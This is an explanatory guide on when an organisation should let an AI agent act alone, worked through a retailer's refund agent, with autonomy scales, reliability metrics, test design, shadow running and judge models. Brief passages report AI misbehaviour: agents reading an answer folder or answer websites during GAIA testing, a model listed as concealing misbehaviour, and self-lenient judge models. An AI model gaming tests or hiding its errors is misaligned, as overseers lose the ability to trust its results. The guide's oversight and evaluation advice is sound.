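# When to let an AI system execute a task, and when to return it to recommending

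## Recommending, acting with approval and acting alone

An organisation that uses an AI system has to decide how much the system may do by itself. It can let the system recommend an action for a person to carry out, act once a person has approved, or act without asking. The system's authority is what the organisation permits it to do. Promotion raises that authority for one kind of task, and demotion lowers it. The choice matters most for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to operate other software, so they can send an email, edit a database or move money.

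Refunds are a useful example because businesses already use agents to process them. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists processing refunds among the jobs a business might give an agent, along with handling queries and managing marketing campaigns. It also says that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. So the business remains responsible however much authority the system has, but that authority affects who decides, who acts, and how far an error spreads before someone stops it.

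### One refund at three levels

Suppose an online retailer runs such a system. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The system reads the message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and produces the answer "refund £35".

At the Recommend level, the system's answer appears as text on a clerk's screen. The clerk decides whether to agree with it, then opens the payment software and makes the payment. A mistake by the system affects the payment only if the clerk accepts it.

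Under Act with approval, the clerk presses a button and the system pays. The clerk still decides but no longer types in the amount, which was tedious but gave them a second look at the case. A new kind of error also becomes possible, because the clerk approves the proposal and not its execution. The system might pay the approved £35 twice after a network fault, or pay it against the wrong order, and the clerk could not prevent either error by checking the proposal more carefully.

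Under Act alone, the retailer sets limits, such as refunds of up to £50 on orders less than sixty days old, and the system pays refunds within them without prior approval. It passes all other cases to a person, which is called escalation. People also check a random share of the completed cases afterwards, called the audit sample. By the time anyone sees an error, the system has already paid the money or wrongly refused the customer.

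Suppose the system handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. A clerk who looks at every case and catches three quarters of the mistakes lets five through. Under Act alone, all 20 go through, and auditors who check 5% of completed cases will find, on average, one of them. The audit helps the retailer estimate how often the system errs but does very little to stop any particular error, which may be acceptable when the errors involve £35 kettles.

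A system that only recommends can still cause harm, although *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) calls the risk at this level minimal because the system cannot act. (Jim Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.) According to the research firm Gartner, as reported by IT-Online, advice can anchor a person's judgement, and people then trust inaccurate outputs through automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's answer. In the refund case, if the system recommends refusing a valid claim and a hurried clerk goes along with it, the customer is £35 worse off although the system never touched a payment. Wrong refusals are also the errors a retailer is least likely to hear about, since some customers will just give up.

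### Capability, access and authority

A system's authority is easy to confuse with its capability and its access. Capability is what the system can do, such as judging 98% of test refunds correctly. Access is what it can reach, such as the order database, the customer's address and the credentials for the payment software. An organisation can change any of the three without changing the others.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also argue for this separation. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on simple, well-defined work. They also separate autonomy from "agency", their word for access, which covers the tools an agent can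 use. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy and low agency if it runs all day in the background without supervision. Another agent may have many tools but stop to ask for feedback before using them.

In practice, problems tend to arise from the system's access. The retailer's policy may cap refunds at £50, but nothing enforces the cap if the system's credentials let it pay any sum. Reavis makes the same point about software: a policy that an AI may modify only development systems is meaningless if the AI can also reach the live ones and nothing prevents it from acting there. He wants a technical component to intercept each proposed action and then permit it, block it or send it to a person. For the retailer, that means payment software that rejects any refund above £50, regardless of the system's output. A system whose job is to recommend should hold no payment credentials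 at all. Gartner likewise describes advisory agents as able to read data but not to write to any system.

Gartner (2026) attributes failures mainly to organisations that do not distinguish an agent's ability to act from the scope of its access, and that apply the same governance to every agent. As a result, according to IT-Online's report, over-restricted simple agents slow work and lead staff to build their own tools without the organisation's knowledge, while under-restricted autonomous agents raise operational, security and compliance risk.

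The same thing can happen within a single system, which is the main reason to set authority for each kind of action and not for the system as a whole. The refund system drafts replies, pays small refunds, pays large ones and changes the bank details refunds are sent to. A clumsy draft takes a clerk a minute to edit. A wrong £20 refund costs £20. A wrong change of bank details may send money to a thief, and the retailer won't get it back. If the retailer had to set one level for all of these, a level strict enough for bank details would have clerks doing every small refund by hand, while one that suited small refunds would let the system change bank details unchecked. Ten thousand correct small refunds are also good evidence about small refunds but almost none about bank details. A sensible retailer might let the system pay refunds under £50 alone, require approval above that, and keep both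 drafts and bank details at Recommend.

Reavis allows for such limits by type of action, scope or value. His example is an AI that approves expenses up to $1,000 and escalates larger ones. He leaves open whether one system should have several levels, and worries that this would make a framework unwieldy. It probably would for a system with two hundred kinds of action, but a refund system has perhaps half a dozen.

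### Published scales of autonomy

The idea that automation comes in degrees is much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They proposed a ten-level scale of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Gartner made nearly the same complaint in 2026, that enterprises treat agents as either locked down or fully trusted. Some critics objected that the scale gave no guidance on how to use it in system design. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, grants this and adds that the original work was never meant to give any.

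Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, went further and offered a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. In the refund case, a system that only recommends does most of the acquiring and analysing, proposes an action and leaves the clerk to carry it out. They also observed that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. A clerk who approves refunds has a different job from one who pays them, and may be better or worse at it.

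Car makers and regulators later took up a six-level scale, the SAE J3016 standard for driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces such scales from undersea vehicles through cars to Feng and colleagues, whose five levels it adopts. Those levels describe the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent hits an obstacle or needs consent to something consequential. An observer can only watch the agent and switch it off.

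*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several recent scales that measure different things. One grades an agent by how many tasks it performs without oversight, and another by the agent's role. Feng and colleagues' scale uses the user's role instead. A fourth, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), grades an agent by whether a person must consent to its actions or can only interrupt them. Similar words on two scales can therefore mean different amounts of authority.

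| Scale | Recommend | Act with approval | Act alone | No close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Advise | Act with approval | Act autonomously | Observe (retrieves and summarises only) |
| Reavis | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 2 (approval of a whole plan), Level 4 (broad scope, people watch for anomalies), Level 5 (sets its own goals) |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator, where the agent only suggests | Operator, where the user approves each suggested action | Approver | Collaborator, Consultant, Observer |
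| OECD, in Lassiter and Bent | Human support | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The word "approver" can be misleading. Under Act with approval, a person consents to every action, whereas Feng and colleagues' approver may hear nothing for hours while the agent makes a long series of decisions. A retailer that reads "the user is an approver" and assumes a clerk will check each refund has granted far more authority than it realizes. Reavis's Level 2 can lead to a similar mistake. If a clerk approves a queue of two hundred refunds with one click, without reading them, the clerk has approved a plan, and the system is acting alone on the individual refunds.

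None of these scales specifies what evidence would justify moving a system from one level to the next. Gartner sets controls for each level, and an agent that acts autonomously needs safeguards including continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold. Reavis requires sign-off, from the business owner at Level 1 up to an executive at Level 4, with reviews that go from yearly to weekly. These precautions are reasonable, but an executive's approval doesn't show that the system handles refunds correctly.

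Feng and colleagues come closest to a test. They propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates", each setting the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would submit a documented argument that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. This would establish how much the agent does alone, but not whether it should. They also sketch an evaluation in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a success threshold T, a person gives a little more help in each further round until it reaches T. This finds the least human involvement the agent needs to reach T. But the evaluator chooses T, and that choice is most of the retailer's problem. The retailer would still have to decide whether 95% is enough or 99.5% is needed, which refunds the threshold covers, and whether a wrong refusal counts the same as a wrong payment.

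### Five assurances and how they lapse

An organisation deciding on a promotion needs assurances, claims about the system that evidence supports well enough for the decision to rest on them. Five bear on it:

- The system performs stably on realistic cases, including the awkward ones, and not only on average.
- Somebody independent of the system and its builders has checked its results.
- The organisation understands how the system fails and what each kind of failure costs.
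- Escalation works, so that the right cases reach a person who has the time and knowledge to judge them.
- Outcomes improve: customers get correct refunds sooner, or at lower cost, than they did before.

The promotion rules determine how strong each assurance must be for a given step. All five assurances hold only for the cases, users, tools, data and environment in place when the organisation gathered the evidence. If these operating conditions change, the evidence may no longer apply, even if nobody has found a fault in it.

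A model change is a deliberate alteration of the model, its instructions, its tools or its settings. The retailer may rewrite the system's instructions, or its supplier may replace the underlying model with a more capable one that scores better on every public test. The retailer's record of correct refunds, however, comes from the old model. Feng and colleagues account for this by proposing certificates that lapse when the model, prompts, tools or environment change. Their example is a new tool that can manipulate a database, which widens the range of situations in which an agent might need to ask for approval. They would let a developer renew a certificate faster after a minor update.

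Rules and conditions can also change while the system stays the same. For example, the retailer may extend its returns period from thirty days to sixty, or start selling in a country with different consumer law. Such changes are at least deliberate and have a date, but if nobody updates the policy the system works from, it will keep applying the old rule as competently as before, and some of its answers will be wrong from that day on.

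Drift has no such date, because nobody decides on it. It is a gradual change in the cases, the right answers or the system's own behaviour. Customers might start attaching AI-generated photographs of damage, or fraudsters might learn which wording gets a refund of £49. The retailer will discover such changes either by checking for them or through its losses. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they identify only after an incident in live use. This is an analyst firm's prediction, so the figure deserves little weight.

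## Stable performance across realistic cases

Developers of benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI systems, usually report one accuracy figure from a single run. Before a retailer lets a system pay refunds on its own, it also needs to know whether the system would decide the same case the same way tomorrow, and whether its errors are spread across many kinds of orders or all fall on one, which an average of 90% doesn't show.

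Suppose two refund systems both score 90% on a test. System A always solves the same 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. System B has a 90% chance of solving each task on any run. Running each task once can't distinguish the two systems, but running each task five times can. A succeeds in all five runs on 90% of the tasks, while B is expected to do so on about 59% (0.9⁵).

A customer's case normally arrives only once, so either system would make about 100 mistakes in 1,000 requests, but the remedies differ. If A fails only on orders paid for with gift vouchers, the retailer can send those orders to clerks and let A pay the rest. No such rule helps with B, because any case may go wrong. Instead, the retailer can run B three times on each case before paying anything and take the majority answer. If the answer is a plain yes or no and the runs err independently, this raises the share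 of right decisions from 90% to about 97%. Repetition doesn't help with A, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

B also treats customers with identical cases differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. The airline then risks damage to its reputation and possibly legal liability. A would treat such customers alike, but that doesn't help them if it wrongly refuses them all.

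### Measuring repeated runs

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k is p^k (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026) and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that solves a task 60% of the time therefore has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. Pass@k suits work where somebody can pick out the good attempt, such as code that a programmer will test anyway. Nobody does this when a system pays refunds on its own, so the retailer should ask its supplier for pass^k.

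The gap between the two can be large. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores were two to three times lower when all three runs had to succeed than when one success was enough. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers work closer to refunds, with 507 business-workflow tasks run 20 times each. The model Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.60% on all 20 runs (its pass^20 score). GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single runs, at 58.31%, yet it solved 46.89% of the tasks on all 20, second only to Claude Opus 5's 47.53%. If Astra had solved every task 58% of the time, it would almost never have solved one on all 20 runs. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks it solves nearly every time, which makes it more like system A than system B.

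Testers can estimate pass^k from attempts they have already run. If a system succeeds in seven of eight attempts at a task, both attempts succeed in 21 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimated pass^2 is 75%. *Bank-World* (2026) averages such fractions over 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each, and warns that they predict future attempts only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed. In one of its settings, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model solved 17 at least once and six all eight times. A bank choosing between them for unattended work would have good reason to prefer the Opus model, but it would still have to find out what those six tasks had in common.

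A few runs are weak evidence of how reliably a system performs any single task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that zero observed successes don't imply a true success rate of zero. Likewise, a perfect score doesn't imply a true success rate of 100%, since a system with a true rate of 90% on a task will pass all of five runs more often than not.

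Rabanser and colleagues condense repeated runs into one score, which they call outcome consistency. For each task t they take the observed success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed. System A scores 1 because p is either 1 or 0 on every task, and B scores 0.8² = 0.64.

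The team's preprint used a different formula, which gave zero to every task whose runs disagreed at all, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, explains the error. The corrected formula gives scores that are slightly too high when there are few runs. For example, five tosses of a fair coin score 0.2 on average, although a coin toss has a true consistency of zero.

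A system can also be consistent by failing every time, so a consistency score alone may not show which of two systems is better. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages, Claude 3 Haiku solved 20.5% of a set of airline customer-service tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 60.3%, but their outcome consistency scores were close, at 0.76 and 0.80.

### The Princeton reliability study

The Princeton researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and identified four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then defined twelve metrics for AI agents.

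| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How far cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
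| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result, averaged over tasks |
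| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the worst breach is, in tasks that have one |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds in a database. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

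Each model attempted every task five times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. To test the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of an injected fault, such as a timeout or server error, and changed date formats and field names in the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any constraints.

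Overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Comparing the two trends needs some care, because the overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness was already close to its maximum for most models, which leaves the average less room to rise. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate solves 80% and scores 0.85. The individual metrics are therefore more useful to a retailer than the overall score.

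Outcome consistency was low across all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Most models handled faults and changed data formats well, although the test covered only some of the disruptions that agents face in practice. Paraphrases caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a different web search. This matters for refunds because customers word their requests differently. The robustness scores are ratios, so a weak model can still score well. Claude 3 Haiku got a perfect 1.0 for wording on τ-bench because it solved about as few tasks after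 rephrasing as before.

On predictability, newer models were better calibrated, though nearly all remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Escalation depends on discrimination as well as calibration, because a system that reports 90% confidence in every case and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to send to a clerk.

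Recent models broke far fewer constraints than older ones. For every model, the most common breach was a wrong amount in a charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because an average would hide the worst violations, which are rare. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They want organisations to treat safety as a hard constraint that good scores elsewhere can't offset. But their safety score is one minus the product of how often breaches occur and how severe they are on average, so it can also hide rare, severe violations. GPT-5.2 scores 0.97 for safety on τ-bench, yet its compliance score of 0.949 means it broke a constraint in about one task in twenty. At that rate, a retailer with 1,000 requests a day would have about 50 breaches a day, and would want to know how serious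 the worst of them were.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. An AI judge assessed safety, and it may have been unreliable. Setting the randomness to zero may also have made agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The case for repeated runs and paraphrased inputs still holds, but these limits mean a retailer can't tell from the published scores whether a model is fit to handle refunds.

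The researchers agree that these measures would be redundant for a model that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they say current models are far from that. Short of perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can differ as much as systems A and B do, and a model can be accurate on clean inputs yet fail when a customer rephrases the request. The consistency score does add less as accuracy rises, even well before 100%. A system with an average accuracy of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Models don't seem to be that accurate on business workflows yet, as no model in *One Success Isn't Reliability* had a pass^20 above 48%.

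The researchers also argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works unattended. They propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into live use, but don't say what those scores should be.

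### Success bars and the length of tasks

Requiring a higher success rate also narrows the range of work that a system is fit for. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this for software work. METR times human experts on over a hundred tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty by human working time, not how long the model can run unattended.

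Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If its success followed the same logistic curve in the logarithm of task length at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be about eight minutes and its 99% horizon just over one minute. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the top of such a curve well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, the example shows that a four-hour 50% horizon is a poor guide to work where one error in a hundred is too many.

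GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older task suite. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a real model can behave like system A on most tasks and like system B on the others, and only repeated runs show which tasks are which.

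METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, with most results falling within the earlier margins of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on the new suite at about 12 hours and reports that METR gives no 80% figure for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its tasks are also cleaner than most real work because they are self-contained and a program can score them, and models do worse on messier tasks. Even though a refund takes a clerk only a few minutes, a 12-hour horizon in software doesn't establish that a model will correctly read an angry, ambiguous refund email 99 times in 100.

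### Building a realistic test set

The retailer therefore has to run its own test. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, engineers need a definition of failure, a list of operating conditions and an operational profile, meaning the mix of demands the system will face. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is well defined for AI agents in general, which may encounter any web page or instruction. The retailer is better placed to define them because it has a written refund policy, a handful of tools and an archive of past requests.

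Testing should start with that archive, because staff who invent test cases tend to write clear ones, with the order number included and one problem per message. A random sample of real requests also includes messier ones, such as a complaint about two orders with a photograph of the wrong product attached. If possible, the sample should cover a full year so that it includes post-Christmas returns.

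The retailer should then divide the cases by type and difficulty, because a good average can hide a failing group. Take the system from the first section, which handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 20 wrong. Its errors might be distributed like this:

| Kind of request | Requests a day | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | 700 | 4 | 99.4% |
| Parcel never arrived | 200 | 2 | 99.0% |
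| Change of mind | 80 | 2 | 97.5% |
| One item from a discounted bundle | 20 | 12 | 40.0% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 20 | 98.0% |

The system fails on most bundles, perhaps because it refunds the item's list price instead of the customer's share of the discounted price. A random test of 100 requests would contain two bundles on average, and about one in eight such tests would contain none. The retailer would see a 98% success rate and promote the system. If it had known about the bundle failures, it could have sent bundles to clerks and let the system handle the remaining 980 requests, with a 99.2% success rate.

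Published tests contain groups like this too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides multi-stage analytical tasks into three tiers, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". In the "divert" tier, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the highest score was 11%, although some of these agents were fairly steady in another tier. The failures recurred when the agents repeated the same tasks, so rerunning the tasks would not have helped.

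To find such groups, the retailer has to test rare cases out of proportion to their share of the work, especially where errors are expensive. It might test 100 requests of each kind in the table, though the number needed depends on the error rate it has to rule out. Suspected fraud and refunds close to the £50 limit also need this extra testing. If the archive holds too few examples, staff can write variations on real ones, but they should report those results separately because nobody knows how often the invented cases would occur.

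Over-sampling distorts the average, so the retailer must weight each group by its real share. With 100 requests of each kind, the system in the table would score only 84% overall, because bundles make up a quarter of the test and just 2% of the work. The correct figure comes from multiplying each success rate by the group's share of live requests and adding up the results:

0.70 × 99.4% + 0.20 × 99.0% + 0.08 × 97.5% + 0.02 × 40.0% ≈ 98%

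The retailer needs both this figure and the separate rates, which it can use to set limits on the system's authority. If the mix changes, for example because of a big promotion on bundles, the retailer can recalculate the average without a new test.

Difficulty is harder to label than type. The retailer can estimate it from how long a clerk took on the case, much as METR uses human working time, or from whether the clerk had to ask a supervisor. Some groups of failing cases will not match any label the retailer thought of, so after the first round someone should read the failures and look for what they share, such as a language, a payment method or a photograph.

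The Princeton methods are easy to apply to these cases. The retailer can run each case several times, reword the customer's message, and make the payment software time out after it has paid, to see whether the system pays again. It should run these tests on a copy of its database and compare the final records with the correct ones, as τ-bench does, because a message saying "your refund is on its way" doesn't prove that the right sum went to the right customer.

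One risk of testing on past cases is that the file may contain the answer. When Princeton audited its GAIA set-up, it found that agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites that publish them. In a refund archive, the clerk's closing note or the payment record can reveal the answer, so the retailer has to remove both before the test. It should also keep the test cases separate from those it uses to improve the system's instructions. METR does this by using a small set of tasks to adjust its set-up and a larger set for the measurement.

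### Shadow running

Even a careful test set contains only past cases, so shadow running checks it against current ones. The system decides live cases as they arrive, and the retailer records its decisions without carrying them out. Clerks handle the same cases as usual. Two weeks of this would cover 14,000 requests, including about 280 bundles, at no risk to any customer. If the system gets 99% of damaged-item claims right in the test but only 95% in shadow running, the test set is missing something that real customers do.

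The clerks should make their own decisions before they see the system's. Otherwise automation bias will inflate the agreement between them. Clerks make mistakes too, so agreement doesn't prove that a decision is correct. Someone else has to judge the cases where clerk and system differ and a sample of those where they agree.

Some failures can't appear in shadow running because the system's decisions aren't carried out. The system makes no payments, so it can't pay a customer twice by mistake. If it would have asked a customer for a photograph, the customer never sees the question, and the retailer can't know how the conversation would have continued. Fraudsters also can't learn to exploit a system that doesn't yet pay anyone. The retailer can test payments on a copy of its software, but the first evidence from real payments and real replies comes under Act with approval.

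## Independent checks on the results

Every success rate in the previous section depends on someone deciding which answers were right. The retailer needs to know whether it can check an individual refund before payment or soon after, and whether anyone without a stake in the answer has checked the overall claim, such as "the system gets 98% right". Either check can exist without the other. For example, an outside firm might confirm the 98% on last year's cases even though nobody can tell whether today's refusal of a claim for a cracked kettle was correct.

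### Checking a single refund

A short program can check some facts about a refund, such as whether the order exists, whether the amount exceeds what the customer paid, and whether the retailer has already refunded it. These tests give the same answer every time and can run before any money moves. Each night, the retailer reconciles the refunds that the system approved with the payment provider's records, looking for payments that appear on only one list or appear twice. This would find the £35 that the system paid twice after a network fault.

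No program can look up whether a customer's kettle was cracked. The retailer sometimes finds out later, when the returned kettle reaches the warehouse or the courier finds the missing parcel, but mostly for refunds it paid. When the system wrongly refuses a refund, the customer keeps the broken kettle and the retailer gets no evidence of the error. If the retailer counts only the errors it discovers, it will overestimate how accurate its refusals are, so clerks need to re-examine a random sample of them.

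A second opinion is more useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had AI models check each other's answers on nine benchmarks. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where a solution can be hard to find but easy to verify, as with a Sudoku. It helped less with factual questions, where the checker needs nearly the same knowledge as the solver. Checking the arithmetic of a refund is like checking a Sudoku, while judging from a photograph whether a kettle broke in transit or after delivery is probably closer to answering a factual question.

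### Five kinds of checker

The table lists the options roughly from the least independent to the most.

| Checker | Cost per case | What it shares with the system | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own report | Almost none | Everything | Errors the system did not detect as it worked |
| A second model | Low | Often training data and habits | Cases that both models misread |
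| Deterministic tests | Almost none, once written | Nothing, if other people write them | Errors nobody wrote a rule for |
| Blinded experts | Minutes of skilled time | The written policy | Cases on which experts disagree |
| Outside auditors | Highest | Little, though the retailer supplies the records | Whatever the retailer does not show them |

Checks usually cost more the more independent they are, but deterministic tests are both cheaper and more independent than a second model, so the retailer should write as many as it can before paying for other checks. These tests are limited by what people think to check. For example, a rule that a bundled item's refund must equal the customer's share of the discounted price would catch all the bundle errors from the previous section, but someone would have to suspect bundles before writing it.

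The system's own report is the weakest evidence of its results. Most models in the Princeton study were badly overconfident on customer-service tasks, and METR (2026) lists concealing misbehaviour as an undesirable tendency of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Blinded experts judge a case without knowing whether a clerk or the system decided it. Their judgments are better evidence, but experts don't always agree. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), researchers chose the better of two chatbot answers without knowing which model wrote which. The two researchers whose labels the team kept agreed on only 266 of 400 items. Refund decisions should be less subjective, but if two experienced clerks agree on only two thirds of damage photographs, a 98% score based on one clerk's marking is weak evidence that the system is accurate.

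### Judge models and shared errors

The retailer can't have experts re-examine 1,000 decisions a day, so it may use a second AI model, called a judge model, to pass or fail each one. The judge is useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the system's. Of the system's 20 wrong decisions a day, 12 are on bundles. If the judge misreads bundle prices in the same way, it passes all 12. If it catches six of the other eight, the retailer sees six errors a day and a success rate of 99.4%, with no sign of a problem with bundles.

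*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how lenient models are when they judge their own work. Twelve models completed tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct, including 177 coding problems with 5,685 tests. Each model then judged its own and the other models' answers, one requirement at a time. For each judge, the researchers calculated how often it wrongly passed requirements that its own answers had failed, and divided that rate by the same rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no bias.

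On the coding tests, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two Gemma models and the largest Qwen model showed no clear bias. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two models.

The researchers compared cases of similar difficulty to test whether GPT-5 fails only on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of four bands. It was the most accurate judge on these tests, at 97%, so a retailer that chose by accuracy alone would have picked the judge most biased towards its own work.

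Lu and colleagues also warn against choosing a judge by accuracy. If a system gets 98% of refund decisions right, a judge that accepts every decision is also 98% accurate, but it catches no errors. They propose measuring verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before checking. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the system's right decisions and half of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, it accepts 931 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so 98.9% of accepted decisions are correct and the gain is 0.9 points. If it instead accepts 90% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 0.1 points, and the judge still sends 49 correct decisions to clerks unnecessarily.

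In the same study, models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their own family, and slightly fewer from models in other families. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend a checker whose answers differ noticeably from the solver's.

Using a judge from a different company may help less than expected, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Two models were more likely to share a wrong answer if they came from the same company, or if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies. A judge marks a wrong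 answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, so the judges in this study overrated models weaker than themselves.

More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

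independent judges. Five small open models, each used with two different prompts to make a panel of ten judges, had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right on 91–93% of the test pairs, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three are worth about 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

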